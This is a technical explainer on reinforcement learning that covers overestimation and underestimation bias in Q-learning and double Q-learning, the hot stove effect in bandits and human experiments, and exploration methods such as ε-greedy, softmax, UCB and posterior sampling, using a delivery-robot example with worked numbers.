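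How quickly the bias fades with experience is harder to work out, since the agent averages over targets that each contain a maximum. Döring, Wille and colleagues (2025), in *ADDQ*, derive a lower bound for one simple case. An action with no reward leads to a state with k further actions, all with the same average reward and normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ. The agent uses a step size of 1/n on the nth visit. After N × k visits, if it has spread them evenly enough, its estimate for the action leading there is too high on average by at least

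γσ √(ln k) / √(π × ln 2 × N)

For ten actions with σ = 1, γ = 0.9 and N = 100, this comes to 0.09. Halving the bound takes four times as many visits. The actual bias will be larger, partly because the estimate still contains targets from the start of learning, when the estimates for later situations were noisiest. The proof relies on a lemma about fixed visit counts, so it is most convincing for an agent that tries the actions on a schedule. If an agent chooses by its estimates, its visit counts depend on the rewards it happened to get.

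### Overestimates that change the choice

If an agent overestimates every action in a state by the same amount, its choices there don't change. But maximization bias is rarely uniform, because it depends on how many actions a state offers and how noisy their estimates are. Even if the error is equal across the actions within each state, the agent may overestimate one state more than another. This distorts the comparison, one step earlier, between actions that lead to those states.

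Döring and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that can go left or right. Both moves earn nothing and lead to a final choice among several actions with random rewards. Suppose the left side has two actions with an average reward of 0.1, the right side has ten with an average reward of −0.1, and each action's rewards have a standard deviation of 3. After 100 tries of every action, each estimate is typically off by about 0.3. The highest estimate then averages 0.27 on the left and 0.36 on the right, so an agent that compares them tends to go right, even though the left side is better. It would need more than 200 tries of every action before the highest estimate was larger on the left, on average.

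In a similar example from Sutton and Barto's textbook, going right ends the episode with a reward of 0, and going left leads to many actions whose rewards average −0.1 with a variance of 1. With ε = 0.1, an agent acting on the true values would go left 5% of the time. Q-learning went left most of the time at first. After long training with a constant step size of 0.1, it still went left about 5% more often than was optimal.

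### Different guarantees for positive and negative errors

The lower limit on m(s′) depends only on the best action, while the upper limit depends on all the actions. *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) uses this asymmetry to prove separate bounds on how fast overestimates and underestimates shrink.

Lee can bound the underestimates by following how errors would spread under a single optimal policy. The bound for overestimates has to allow for every possible sequence of policies, because any overrated action might supply the maximum in a target. The guaranteed rate at which overestimates shrink is therefore never faster than the rate for underestimates, and in some problems it is slower. With a constant step size, both bounds also include a noise term that doesn't shrink with time.

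These are upper bounds, so a gap between them doesn't mean the errors themselves always differ in this way. Lee states that a particular run may not show the asymmetry, and that the theorems don't prove that Q-learning's average error is positive.

Lee does construct a case where the asymmetry appears. It has one state and two actions, which both earn 0 and lead back to the same state, so both are worth 0. The discount factor is 0.9, the step size is 0.05, and the starting estimates are −20 for the first action and +1 for the second. Each step has a 90% chance of updating the first action and a 10% chance of updating the second, and Lee follows the average effect of these updates.

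The second action's overestimate shrinks by only 0.05% per step, because the action's target includes its own inflated value. At that rate, the error takes about 1,400 steps to halve. The first action's underestimate starts 20 times larger but is gone after about 69 steps. The first action's value then becomes too high, because its targets also include the second action's inflated value, and its error ends up at about 91% of the second action's.

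The unequal chances explain much of this difference. If the second action received 90% of the updates, the two errors would shrink at nearly the same rate, roughly half a per cent per step. Lee's analysis also fixes these chances in advance, so an action keeps getting updates no matter how low its estimate falls. An agent that chose actions by these estimates would instead mostly take the overrated one.

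### Double Q-learning

Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz described the problem for Q-learning in 1993, in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They focused on the noise that arises when a network can only approximate the values. The same effect appears wherever people choose by estimates. Decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse, after a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler. Someone who picks the project with the highest estimated value should expect to be disappointed, even if none of the estimates is biased. Zhu and Rigotti (2021), in *Self-correcting Q-Learning*, also point to research on auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who most overrated the prize.

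The bias arises because the agent uses the same noisy estimates to choose an action and to judge how good that action is. In 2010, Hado van Hasselt proposed double Q-learning, which separates the two jobs. The agent keeps two tables of estimates, Q_A and Q_B, and usually acts on their average.

1. It picks one of the tables at random to update, say Q_A.
2. It finds the action a∗ with the highest estimate in Q_A for the next state s′.
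3. It looks up the value of that action in Q_B and revises Q_A(s,a) ← Q_A(s,a) + α [ r + γQ_B(s′,a∗) − Q_A(s,a) ].

When the algorithm picks Q_B, the tables swap roles. If an action has the highest estimate in Q_A only by luck, Q_B probably doesn't have the same error, because it learned from different experience.

Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and each table's estimate of each action is independently 1 too high or 1 too low, with equal probability. A single table's highest estimate averages 1.25, which is 0.25 too high. With two tables, Q_A is used to choose the action and Q_B to estimate its value. The worse action is chosen in one case out of four, when Q_A's estimate is too low for the better action and too high for the worse one. Q_B's estimate is right on average for whichever action is chosen, so the result averages ¾ × 1 + ¼ × 0 = 0.75, which is 0.25 too low.

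Double Q-learning has therefore replaced an overestimate with an underestimate of the same size. Zhu and Rigotti explain that, with two independent and unbiased sets of estimates, the result is on average no higher than the true maximum. It is lower if Q_A sometimes picks a worse action, and the bias is zero if all the actions are equally good.

In practice, agents don't quite fit this description. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single state with between 20 and 80 actions. Each action's rewards had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and the discount factor γ was 0.95. After 10,000 updates, Q-learning's highest estimate was above the true value of 0 and double Q-learning's was below it. Both errors grew with the number of actions.

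They conclude that double Q-learning is always biased downwards. That is stronger than the theory supports, since it predicts no bias for independent tables when all the actions are tied. A plausible cause of the downward bias is that the agent chose its own data. After a few bad rewards, it would have turned to other actions, leaving low estimates in both tables.

Underestimates can also lead to wrong choices. To their left-or-right problem, Döring and colleagues add a third option that ends the episode with a reward of 0. Going left is slightly better, but an agent that underestimates the value of going left may stop instead. In the same problem, an overestimate can lead Q-learning to go right, and an underestimate can keep double Q-learning from going left.

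Many variants aim for a bias between those of standard Q-learning and double Q-learning. Li, Tan and colleagues take the few actions rated highest in one table and use the other table's highest estimate among them. Taking only one action gives double Q-learning, and taking all of them brings back the upward bias. Zhu and Rigotti use a single table, compare each estimate with its previous value, and choose the next action by a figure that discounts recent changes. Both methods have a setting that controls the correction, and the right setting depends on noise the agent doesn't know in advance.

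ADDQ, a method by Döring and colleagues, adjusts the mixture of Q-learning and double Q-learning separately for each state and action. The agent learns a distribution of returns for each action instead of only the average. The target relies more on double Q-learning when an action's returns are widely spread compared with those of the other actions in the state, and more on Q-learning when the spread is comparatively small. On ten Atari games, ADDQ was more reliable than either method alone. On simulated robot-control tasks, it did much worse than clipped double Q-learning, which takes the lower of two estimates.

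### Tests with neural networks

Double DQN, the best-known version of double Q-learning for neural networks, trains only one network. The current network picks the next action, and the target network, an older copy of it, supplies that action's value. Because the two networks have much the same errors, both are likely to overestimate the same actions.

Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, compared this with a method closer to van Hasselt's original. They trained two sets of estimates, each using the other to evaluate its choices, and drew a separate batch of stored experience for each. The two sets shared all of the network's layers except the last. They measured overestimation by comparing the predicted values with the returns the agent then achieved in testing. The baseline was therefore the value of the agent's own policy, which may be well below the optimal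 value.

Across 57 Atari games, with five runs per game, Double DQN overestimated values in all but one game. The new method overestimated less in 42 games and scored better in 47. It did 31% better on a summary measure that scales each score against human play and leaves out the extremes.

It also updated its network half as often, which alone could have slowed the build-up of errors. Nagarajan and colleagues checked this on 11 games by doubling the update rate. Overestimation was still lower than with Double DQN, although the scores got worse.

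Separating the two sets of estimates more fully made the estimates lower. With two entirely separate networks, the agent often underestimated values. It still beat Double DQN by 23% on the summary measure, a smaller gain than with shared layers. Also giving each network its own store of experience lowered the estimates further and made the agent play much worse. Sharing layers therefore seems to help the networks learn, even though it lets the two sets of estimates share errors.

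Agents that overestimated less did not reliably play better in these experiments. Omura and colleagues say some overestimation may even be useful early in training, because an agent is more likely to try the actions it overrates and so find out what they are worth.

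## Why overestimates get corrected and underestimates persist

An agent tends to try the actions it overrates, and the resulting rewards then lower its estimates of them. It may never try an action it underrates, so that estimate may never be corrected. This argument depends on three premises.

1. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate.
2. An action's estimate changes only when the agent takes that action.
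3. When the agent takes an action, its estimate moves towards the true value, at least on average.

An agent that favors actions with higher estimated values is more likely to try an action it overestimates, and each trial reduces the error. It is less likely to try an action it underestimates, and without a trial the error remains.

The purely greedy delivery robot rates the stairs at 5 and the lift at 3, so it never takes the lift, and its estimate for the lift is still 3 after a million trips. In the opposite case, the lift is really worth 3 and the robot rates it at 8. It takes the lift, gets 3, and lowers its estimate to 7.5. After n rides the estimate is 3 + 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 5.15 after eight rides and 4.94 after nine. The robot then switches to the stairs, having lost 2 points on each of the nine trips.

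The table adds two smaller errors. The stairs are always worth 5, and the robot always rates them correctly.

| True value of lift | First estimate | What the robot does | Last estimate | Points lost in 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 6 | Always takes the lift | 8 | 0 |
| 8 | 3 | Always takes the stairs | 3 | 3,000 |
| 3 | 8 | Takes the lift nine times, then the stairs | 4.94 | 18 |
| 3 | 4 | Always takes the stairs | 4 | 0 |

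So some underestimates get corrected, and some overestimates don't. An estimate of 6 is too low for the lift, but the lift still ranks first, so the robot keeps riding it and learns its value. An estimate of 4.94 is almost 2 points too high and stays that way because the robot has stopped riding the lift, but this error doesn't reduce the robot's reward.

In a one-step task like this, an error that persists and reduces reward is always an underestimate. If a greedy agent settles permanently on an inferior action, its estimate for that action approaches the true value because it keeps taking the action. Its estimate for the best action can't be higher than this value, or the agent would switch. The agent must therefore underestimate the best action by at least as much as it loses on each choice.

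The third premise is less likely to hold in longer tasks, because trying an overestimated action may do little to correct its value if the agent also overestimates the value of the next state.

### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named this asymmetry the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has been on a hot stove will never go near one again, even a cold one. They argued that when people and organisations seem to dislike risk and resist change, as they often do, this needn't reflect a preference for safety. A learner that repeats what has worked will turn against options that at first look worse than they are, and risky or unfamiliar options are the most likely to look that way.

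When an action is risky, one bad result can turn a correct estimate of its value into an underestimate. Suppose the lift gives the robot 10 points on nine trips out of ten and −10 when it gets stuck. The lift is still worth 8 on average, and this time the robot starts with that estimate. With a step size of 0.2, getting stuck on the first ride lowers the estimate to 4.4, and the robot takes the stairs from then on.

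With a step size of 0.1, the same ride lowers the estimate only to 6.2, so the robot keeps using the lift. The smaller step size delays the mistake but doesn't prevent it. The estimate can never rise above 10, and even from 10, three stuck rides in a row lower it to 8, 6.2 and then 4.58. Three stuck rides in a row first occur after about 1,110 rides on average, so the robot will eventually stop using the lift permanently, even though it is the better action. If the lift's reward were exactly 8 every time, this would never happen.

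Denrell and March found that slower, less precise or more forgetful learning makes a learner more willing to take risks and try new things. Such a learner also stays longer with options that really are poor. In the mirror case above, the robot needs nine rides to give up a bad lift with a step size of 0.1, but only five with a step size of 0.2.

### Fewer trials instead of none

The asymmetry can appear even when a learner doesn't avoid an option completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) considers a learner that collects less data after a bad start. The payoffs come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The learner draws two payoffs. If their average is positive, it draws ten more; otherwise it draws one more. It then averages all the payoffs it has drawn.

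The average of the first two draws is equally likely to be positive or negative. When it's positive, its mean is 0.564. The later draws average 0, and the first two make up 2 of 12 observations, so the expected final average is 0.564 × 2/12 = 0.094. When the first average is negative, its mean is −0.564, and the first two draws make up 2 of 3 observations, so the expected final average is −0.564 × 2/3 = −0.376. The mean of 0.094 and −0.376 is −0.141, although the true value is 0.

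Denrell reports that 58.7% of the final averages are negative. The exact share is about 58.5%. Out of 1,000 learners, about 500 start with a positive average, and 183 of them end up below zero. The rest start with a negative average, and only 98 of them end up above zero.

The same holds for any payoff distribution with a finite mean, provided the learner draws more after a better start. If x̄ is the average of the first k draws and n is the number of draws that follow, the bias in the final average is

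k × Cov( x̄, 1/(k + n) )

where Cov is the covariance, which is negative when one quantity tends to fall as the other rises. If a higher first average leads to more draws, 1/(k + n) falls as x̄ rises, and the bias is negative. A learner who instead investigates bad starts more thoroughly ends up with averages that are too high. In either case the bias fades as the number of draws grows, including the number that follow a bad start.

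Denrell also proves the result for a learner that moves its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new payoff, as the robot does. With a step size of 0.1, 90% of an early error remains after one more trial, but only 35% after ten.

### Bayesian learners

A learner that averages its payoffs doesn't account for how little data an estimate rests on. A Bayesian learner does so by starting with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible true values, and revising it by the rules of probability as data arrive. Its estimate is the mean of the revised distribution, which stays close to the prior mean when there is little data.

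Denrell shows that such estimates are unbiased on average, even if the number of draws depends on the results of earlier ones. A Bayesian learner that expects further draws to raise its estimate should have raised it already. The expected revision is therefore always zero, however many draws follow, so the average estimate across many learners stays equal to the prior mean.

Yet more than half of the estimates can be below that mean. In Denrell's example, each learner faces an option whose true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and each payoff is that value plus noise with variance 1. The learner again draws two payoffs, then ten more if its estimate is positive and one more if not. The estimates average 0, but 53.4% are negative. With noisier payoffs, the share rises to 57.7%.

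The two results are consistent because many mildly negative estimates balance a smaller number of strongly positive ones. A Bayesian learner's estimate is three quarters of the average observed payoff after three draws, and twelve thirteenths of it after twelve.

Denrell says most learners underestimate the option, but he is comparing their estimates with the prior mean of 0. 53.4% of learners think their option is worth less than 0, and half of the options really are. If each estimate is compared with the true value of that learner's own option, exactly half are too low, because the revised distribution is normal and therefore symmetric around the estimate.

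### Each estimate too low, the highest too high

While Denrell's learner studies one option, Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove a similar result for a choice among several. They assume that, other things equal, raising an option's average never makes the procedure less likely to pick it. They also assume that when the procedure passes over an option, that option's past results don't affect which of the others it picks. Under these conditions, the expected average of every option at any fixed time is at or below its true value. The two are equal only if the number of times the option is tried doesn't depend on its own results.

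Greedy and ε-greedy choice meet both conditions, and so do some algorithms that direct their exploration towards less-tried options. Exploring can therefore reduce this bias but doesn't remove it.

Nie and colleagues work out an exact example in which a greedy learner tries options A and B once each, then tries the one that did better, choosing A if they tie. Suppose each option gives a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability, so that each is worth 0.5. The first two trials then have four equally likely outcomes.

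| First result of A | First result of B | Third trial | Expected average of A | Expected average of B | Expected higher average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | A | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | A | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 1 | B | 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0 | 0 | A | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| **Mean** | | | **0.4375** | **0.4375** | **0.6875** |

Each option's average is too low by 0.0625, but the higher of the two averages is too high by 0.1875. This overestimate is the maximization bias that inflates Q-learning's targets. An agent can therefore underrate each of its actions on average and still overrate the value of its best choice. *On conditional versus marginal bias in multi-armed bandits* (2020) relates the sign of the bias in general to how the learner samples, when it stops and which option it then looks at.

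Nie and colleagues also simulated three options with true values of 2, 1.5 and 1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1. With lil' UCB, an algorithm that gives less-tried options an advantage, the bias in the best option's estimated value soon approached zero. With greedy choice, the bias levelled off below zero because in some runs the learner permanently stopped choosing the best option after a bad start.

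### Greedy agents that settle on the wrong action

Problems like these, with a single state and several actions that give random rewards, are called multi-armed bandits, after slot machines. Researchers measure performance in them by regret, the reward an agent loses compared with always taking the best action. If an agent settles on an inferior action, its regret grows in proportion to time.

In the simplest case, an underestimate becomes permanent after two trials. If the better of two actions first yields a reward of 0 and the other yields 1, a greedy agent that compares average rewards never takes the better action again, because the other action's average may fall but can never reach 0.

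More starting data makes such bad luck rarer, but more slowly than one might expect. *Bandit Social Learning* (Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues, 2023) models customers who choose between two products. Each customer reads every earlier review, buys the product with the better average and leaves a review. Both products start with N reviews. If the better product pleases half its buyers, the chance that its first N reviews are all bad is 1 in 2ᴺ, or about 1 in 1,000 for ten reviews.

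But the better product can lose without such an extreme start, if its average is somewhat low by chance and the other product's average stays above it. Banihashem and colleagues prove that when the products differ by less than about 1/√N, too little to detect reliably from the starting reviews, the chance that nobody ever buys the better one is at least a constant divided by √N. A hundred times as many starting reviews would lower this minimum chance only tenfold.

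Pessimistic customers, who judge each product by the low end of a plausible range, run a similar risk of never correcting an underestimate. So do Bayesian customers who choose by their current estimates, because even with unbiased beliefs they have no reason to buy the product that looks worse.

*The Greedy Advantage in Finite-Horizon Bandits* (Zhou, Li and Wang, 2026) shows which action a greedy agent settles on when rewards are either 0 or 1. We can picture each action as having a list of rewards written in advance. Whenever the agent takes an action, it reads the next entry on that action's list. The average of the entries read so far rises and falls, and at some point reaches its lowest level. Ties aside, the agent settles on the action whose lowest average is the highest. It abandons every other action by the time that action's average reaches its lowest level, because the average of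 the action it settles on never falls that far.

The agent can therefore abandon the best action because of one bad stretch early in that action's list, when a few results still have a large effect on the average. Hundreds of good rewards may follow, but the agent never sees them.

Settling on the wrong action matters more the longer the agent runs, because the agent loses reward with every later choice, while exploring loses reward from the start. Zhou and colleagues study agents that stay greedy but add imaginary successes to each action's record, so that it takes a longer run of bad luck to drop an action. As the number of imaginary successes grows, the chance of settling on the wrong action falls exponentially, but the agent spends more time on poor actions before dropping them.

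For a short enough run, the paper's upper bound on regret is lowest with no imaginary successes, which makes the agent purely greedy. For longer runs, the number of imaginary successes is set to suit the run's length, and in the paper's simulations these agents matched or beat several well-known exploring algorithms. The agents' regret still grows in proportion to time in the long run, but so slowly that it looked almost flat over 5,000 choices.

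Greedy choice can also do well when there are very many actions and many of them are nearly optimal. The agent may wrongly drop many good actions, but it loses little if it settles on another that is almost as good. Banihashem and colleagues cite work on such problems by Bayati and colleagues and by Jedor and colleagues.

### When one action gives information about another

The argument also assumes that an agent learns nothing about an action without taking it. That's true of a table with separate entries, but an agent may know something about how the rewards are related. If the robot knew that the values of the stairs and the lift always add up to 13, it could infer from a single climb worth 5 that the lift is worth 8.

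In *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025) work out when this kind of knowledge is enough. Their agent knows a finite set of possible reward functions, one of which is the true one. Each function assigns an average reward to every action. After each reward, the agent finds the function that best fits all its data so far and takes the action with the highest average reward under that function.

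They call a problem self-identifiable if learning the exact average reward of any suboptimal action is enough to show that it is suboptimal. In symbols, let f∗ be the true function. For every suboptimal action a and every possible function f,

if f(a) = f∗(a), then a is also suboptimal under f

A problem without this property has a "decoy", a false reward function that correctly predicts the reward of its own best action, even though another action is actually better. An agent that believes the decoy takes the action it ranks best, gets the reward it expects, and sees no evidence of its error.

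The robot's original problem has a decoy, which is a false world where the stairs are worth 5, as they are in the real world, but the lift is worth 3, so the stairs are the best choice. Once the robot knows that the two values add up to 13, it can rule out this world, where they add up to 8. The problem becomes self-identifiable, and greedy choice succeeds.

Slivkins and colleagues prove in general that if a problem is self-identifiable, a greedy agent's expected regret grows at most logarithmically with time, whatever data the agent starts with. If the problem is not self-identifiable, an agent that starts with one trial of each action has a positive chance of choosing the decoy's best action forever. It does so if the first trials of the other actions happen to fit the decoy and the average reward of the chosen action then stays close to its true value.

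Knowing that rewards follow a simple formula may not be enough. Suppose an agent sets two switches, each to +1 or −1, and its average reward is

w₁ × (first switch) + w₂ × (second switch)

The true weights are 0.75 and 0.25, so setting both switches to +1 is best and earns 1. An agent that estimates the weights as 0.25 and −0.25 will set the first switch to +1 and the second to −1. It expects 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5 and gets 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5. It expects 0 from the best setting, so it has no reason to try that setting. Slivkins and colleagues prove that almost all linear problems of this kind have decoys.

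A greedy agent can correct its underestimates of actions it doesn't take if the circumstances vary from one choice to the next. Suppose each action has a list of features that differ each time, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. If every action's features vary enough, the agent will see enough combinations to work out all the weights, whichever actions it prefers, and will then also know the value of actions it hasn't taken. Greedy choice succeeds in such problems, but it fails in almost all problems where the agent knows only that similar actions in similar circumstances earn similar rewards.

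Slivkins and colleagues attribute these successes to the problem being easy, rather than to any merit of greedy choice. In a self-identifiable problem, any algorithm succeeds as long as it stops taking an action once it is confident that it knows the action's reward and that the action is suboptimal. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) draws the matching conclusion that some chance of failure is typical in multi-armed bandits.

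That chance may be very small, however. Slivkins and colleagues prove a lower limit for it that shrinks exponentially as the number of actions grows or as the possible reward functions become harder to tell apart. Their main theorem also assumes that the true reward function is among those the agent considers. The theorem extends to tasks with several steps, but there the greedy agent chooses a whole policy using the most likely model of the environment, which is quite different from Q-learning.

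### Experiments with people

Fujikawa (2009), in *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*, tested 42 students in Kyoto on three problems. In each problem, the students chose between two unmarked buttons 400 times. They saw the points they had just won and their running total, but never what the other button would have paid. Each point was worth 0.3 yen.

In the first problem, one button always paid 3 points. The other paid 4 points 80% of the time and nothing otherwise, an average of 3.2. The students chose this better but riskier button 48% of the time. In the third problem, the safe button still paid 3 points, and the risky one paid 32 points 10% of the time, which again averages 3.2. The students chose the risky button 22% of the time.

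Individual students differed widely from these averages. In the first problem, eight of the 42 students pressed the better button on fewer than 5% of trials, while three pressed it on more than 95%. In the third problem, 20 students pressed the better button on fewer than 5% of trials.

Fujikawa attributes part of this avoidance to the hot stove effect. The first problem is the stronger evidence, because people often rely on a few recent results, which should have favoured the risky button there. In most small samples, 4 points comes up far more often than 0. Barron and Erev had found in earlier experiments with the same problem that people chose the risky button 63% of the time, and Fujikawa takes his lower figure as a sign that the hot stove effect is stronger than they had thought.

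This evidence is weak because it comes from comparing students in different experiments. Fujikawa had no control group that saw the payoffs of both buttons. Such a group would have removed the hot stove effect and left other causes in place. Some students may have preferred a guaranteed payoff. Two of the eight who avoided the better button in the first problem never pressed it, so a bad result can't be why they avoided it.

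Selective attention may create related traps. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* reports simulations and an experiment in which people who attended to only some features of the options developed a similar lasting bias. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, covers studies that explain risk aversion and mistrust of others in the same way.

Such experiments can show whether people learn in a way that produces the asymmetry. For an algorithm with a known rule, we can calculate whether it does. Take a greedy learner that tries both of Fujikawa's buttons once in the first problem, then always presses the one with the higher average payoff, choosing the risky one if they tie. It gives up the risky button as soon as more than a quarter of the presses on it have paid nothing. The chance that this has happened is 20% after one press, 36% after two and 49% after three. The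 chance that it ever happens is 75%, by a standard result on random walks.

Such a learner would press the better button on fewer than 30% of trials on average, compared with the students' 48%. In the third problem, it would have a 90% chance of abandoning the better button after a single press.

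## How exploration retests actions that look worse

The greedy robot estimates the lift's value at 3 and the stairs' at 5, so it never takes the lift and never learns that the lift is worth 8. After n lift rides, the estimate would be 8 − 5 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 4.72 after four rides and 5.05 after five. An exploration rule therefore has to make the robot take the lift five times while the lift still looks worse than the stairs. After that, the robot chooses the lift without needing to explore.

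### Random exploration

Under the ε-greedy rule, an agent with k actions takes each non-greedy action with probability ε/k, however low its estimated value. With ε = 0.1 and two actions, the robot rides the lift on 5% of its visits while the lift looks worse. It needs 20 visits on average to take one ride, so it needs 100 to take five. The robot climbs the stairs on 95 of those visits and loses 285 points. In about 5% of runs, it needs more than 180 visits to take five rides.

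The robot keeps making random choices after its estimates are right, so it then takes the stairs on 5% of visits. This reduces its reward by an average of 0.15 points per visit. Lowering ε to 0.01 would cut this loss to a tenth, but the five rides would take 1,000 visits.

Softmax, or Boltzmann exploration, gives actions with higher estimates a higher probability:

P(a | s) = exp( Q(s,a)/τ ) / sum over b of exp( Q(s,b)/τ )

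The temperature τ sets how random the choice is. At a high temperature the agent chooses almost uniformly, and at a low one almost greedily. With τ = 1, the robot initially picks the lift with probability e³/(e³ + e⁵), or about 12%. Each ride raises the lift's estimate, so the probability climbs to 18%, 26%, 34% and 43%. The robot needs about 23 visits on average to complete the five rides.

Softmax does well here partly because the temperature suits the size of the rewards. If all rewards and estimates were ten times as large, a robot using the same temperature would take the lift on only one visit in 485 million. Softmax also tests an action less often the more the agent underrates it. If the robot's estimate for the lift started at −10, it would wait about 3.3 million visits for its first ride, while an ε-greedy robot would still wait only 20.

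Neither rule depends on how much evidence supports an estimate. Even if the lift really were worth 3 and the robot had ridden it 1,000 times, an ε-greedy robot would still ride it on 5% of visits. Osband, Van Roy and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions*, call such methods dithering and object that they keep trying actions the agent knows to be inferior. Another trial of an action with a low estimate is justified only if the estimate is uncertain enough that the action might be the best.

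### Optimistic starting values

An agent can explore without random choices if its estimates start high enough. If no reward exceeds r_max, no action can be worth more than r_max/(1 − γ), so an agent that starts every estimate at that value doesn't underrate any action at first. It acts greedily, gets less than it estimated, lowers that estimate and switches to another action. An action's estimate can't fall below the others until the agent has tried it.

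Suppose the robot starts with estimates of 20 for both the stairs and the lift. It switches between them as both estimates fall. The stairs' estimate drops below 8 on the sixteenth climb, and the lift's estimate never drops that far. The robot therefore takes the lift on every trip after its 63rd, and its total loss stays at 48 points.

But the high starting values prompt exploration only at the start. Suppose the lift is faulty at first and worth only 3. The robot tries both routes, and after 21 rides its estimate for the lift is 4.86, just below its estimate for the stairs. It correctly settles on the stairs. Then someone repairs the lift, which is now worth 8. A single ride would raise the estimate to 5.17 and put the lift ahead, but nothing prompts the robot to take that ride. An ε-greedy robot would take it after 20 visits on average.

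Noisy rewards can cancel the effect of optimistic starting values too early. A run of bad results may push a good action's estimated value below those of other actions, and the agent then has no reason to return to it. If the step size is 1/n on the nth visit, the first reward completely replaces the starting value, so high starting values guarantee only one trial of each action.

### Upper confidence bounds

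Instead of relying on the starting values, an agent can keep adding a bonus that depends on how often it has tried each action. In the upper confidence bound (UCB) algorithm, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, the agent takes the action with the highest

average reward of a + √( 2 ln(T²/p) / N(a) )

N(a) is the number of times the agent has tried action a, T is the total number of choices it will make, and p is a small probability that helps set the size of the bonus. This version assumes a single state and normally distributed noise with variance 1.

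Each time the robot takes the stairs, their bonus shrinks and the lift's does not, so the lift's total can move ahead even though its estimate hasn't changed. With T = 1,000 and p = 0.1, the bonus is 5.68/√N. Suppose the robot adds this bonus to its usual estimates and counts each starting estimate as one trial. The stairs start at 10.68 and the lift at 8.68. After two climbs, the stairs are down to 8.28, so the robot takes the lift. It completes its five rides by the eleventh visit. If it had already ridden the lift 1,000 times and found it to be worth 3, the lift's bonus would be only 0.18 and the robot would not take it.

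The guarantee for UCB limits the agent's regret. If Δ(a) is the average loss from taking action a once instead of the best action, then

regret after T choices = sum over a of Δ(a) × N(a)

An ε-greedy agent with a constant ε keeps taking worse actions at a constant rate, so its regret grows in proportion to T, the number of steps. Chen and colleagues show why UCB does better.

1. With high probability, each action's observed average is within one bonus of its true average.
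2. The best action's total is then at least its true average.
3. An inferior action's total is at most its true average plus two bonuses.
4. The agent therefore takes an inferior action only while its bonus is at least Δ(a)/2, which means that N(a) is at most 8 ln(T²/p)/Δ(a)².

Suppose an inferior action costs 0.5 per trial and p is 0.1. In 10,000 choices, the agent takes it at most about 665 times on average. In a million choices, the limit rises only to about 960. If some actions are nearly as good as the best, the agent needs more trials to tell them apart, but each mistake costs less. Over all such problems, expected regret with A actions is at most

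8 √( A T ln(T²/p) )

The average loss per choice therefore shrinks towards zero. Apart from logarithmic factors, no algorithm has a better worst-case guarantee.

The guarantee assumes that rewards don't change. Mendelson and Tadmor (2025), in *Fooling Algorithms in Non-Stationary Bandits using Belief Inertia*, show that a single change can keep agents that average all their past rewards from switching to an action that has become better. In their example, one action always pays 0.5, and another pays 0 for the first half of the run and 1 for the second half. The second action's average can't reach 0.5 until the agent has seen as many ones as zeros from it. An ε-greedy agent explores at the same rate in both halves, so there is at least an even chance that its random trials won't produce enough ones before the run ends. Its regret over T steps is at least T/8 for any ε. UCB also has regret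 proportional to T in some cases with one change.

Forgetting old data helps, but it also has drawbacks. Mendelson and Tadmor study a version of UCB that uses only data from the most recent choices. With a short memory, the agent keeps retesting actions it had rightly dropped, and with a long one it reacts slowly to changes. They prove that for every memory length there is a problem with at most one change where this algorithm's regret is at least of order T^(2/3), while another known algorithm keeps regret close to √T. The robot's constant step size also makes it forget old data, which is why one ride on the repaired lift would be enough.

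### Posterior sampling

A Bayesian agent can use its uncertainty directly. In posterior sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, the agent keeps a probability distribution over the value of each action. At each choice it draws one value at random from every distribution and takes the action with the highest draw:

a = the action with the largest Q̃(s,a), where Q̃ is a random draw from the agent's beliefs given its data

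The agent takes each action with a probability equal to its current belief that the action is best. It retests an action that looks worse when it draws a high value from its distribution of beliefs about that action's value, which happens often if the distribution is wide and rarely if it is narrow.

Suppose the robot knows that the stairs are worth 5, and its belief about the lift is a normal distribution with mean 3 and standard deviation 2. A draw from this belief exceeds 5 about 16% of the time, so the robot first takes the lift after about six visits. If it assumes that rewards have noise with standard deviation 1, a reward of 8 moves the mean to 7 and reduces the standard deviation to 0.89. The robot then takes the lift on 99% of visits.

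The method depends on the agent's uncertainty matching the likely error in its estimates. An agent that is too sure of a wrong estimate explores hardly more than a greedy one. With the same mean of 3 but a standard deviation of 0.5, for example, the robot would try the lift about once in 32,000 visits.

### Optimism on purpose and by accident

A UCB bonus is a deliberate overestimate. Unlike maximization bias, it is largest for the actions the agent has tried least, and it shrinks each time the agent tries the action. It is also large enough, with a known probability, to make up for an underestimate of the best action's value.

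Accidental overestimation comes from noise, so it may raise the estimate of the wrong action. If lucky rewards raised the stairs' estimate from 5 to 6 and it stayed there, the robot would need nine lift rides instead of five to rate the lift higher. Maximization bias can also raise the estimated value of a state in which the agent underrates the best action. Overestimation therefore doesn't ensure that the agent will retest the action it underrates, although Omura and colleagues suggest that it may help early exploration.

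A deliberate bonus can also fail if it is too small relative to the noise. *Variance Driven Exploration* (Luong, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes an action that gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.3 and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 0.60. A steadier action is worth 0.59. After 40 trials each, the better action happens to average 0.42, and a bonus of 1/√40 raises it only to 0.58, so the agent stops trying it. An average that low occurs about 11% of the time.

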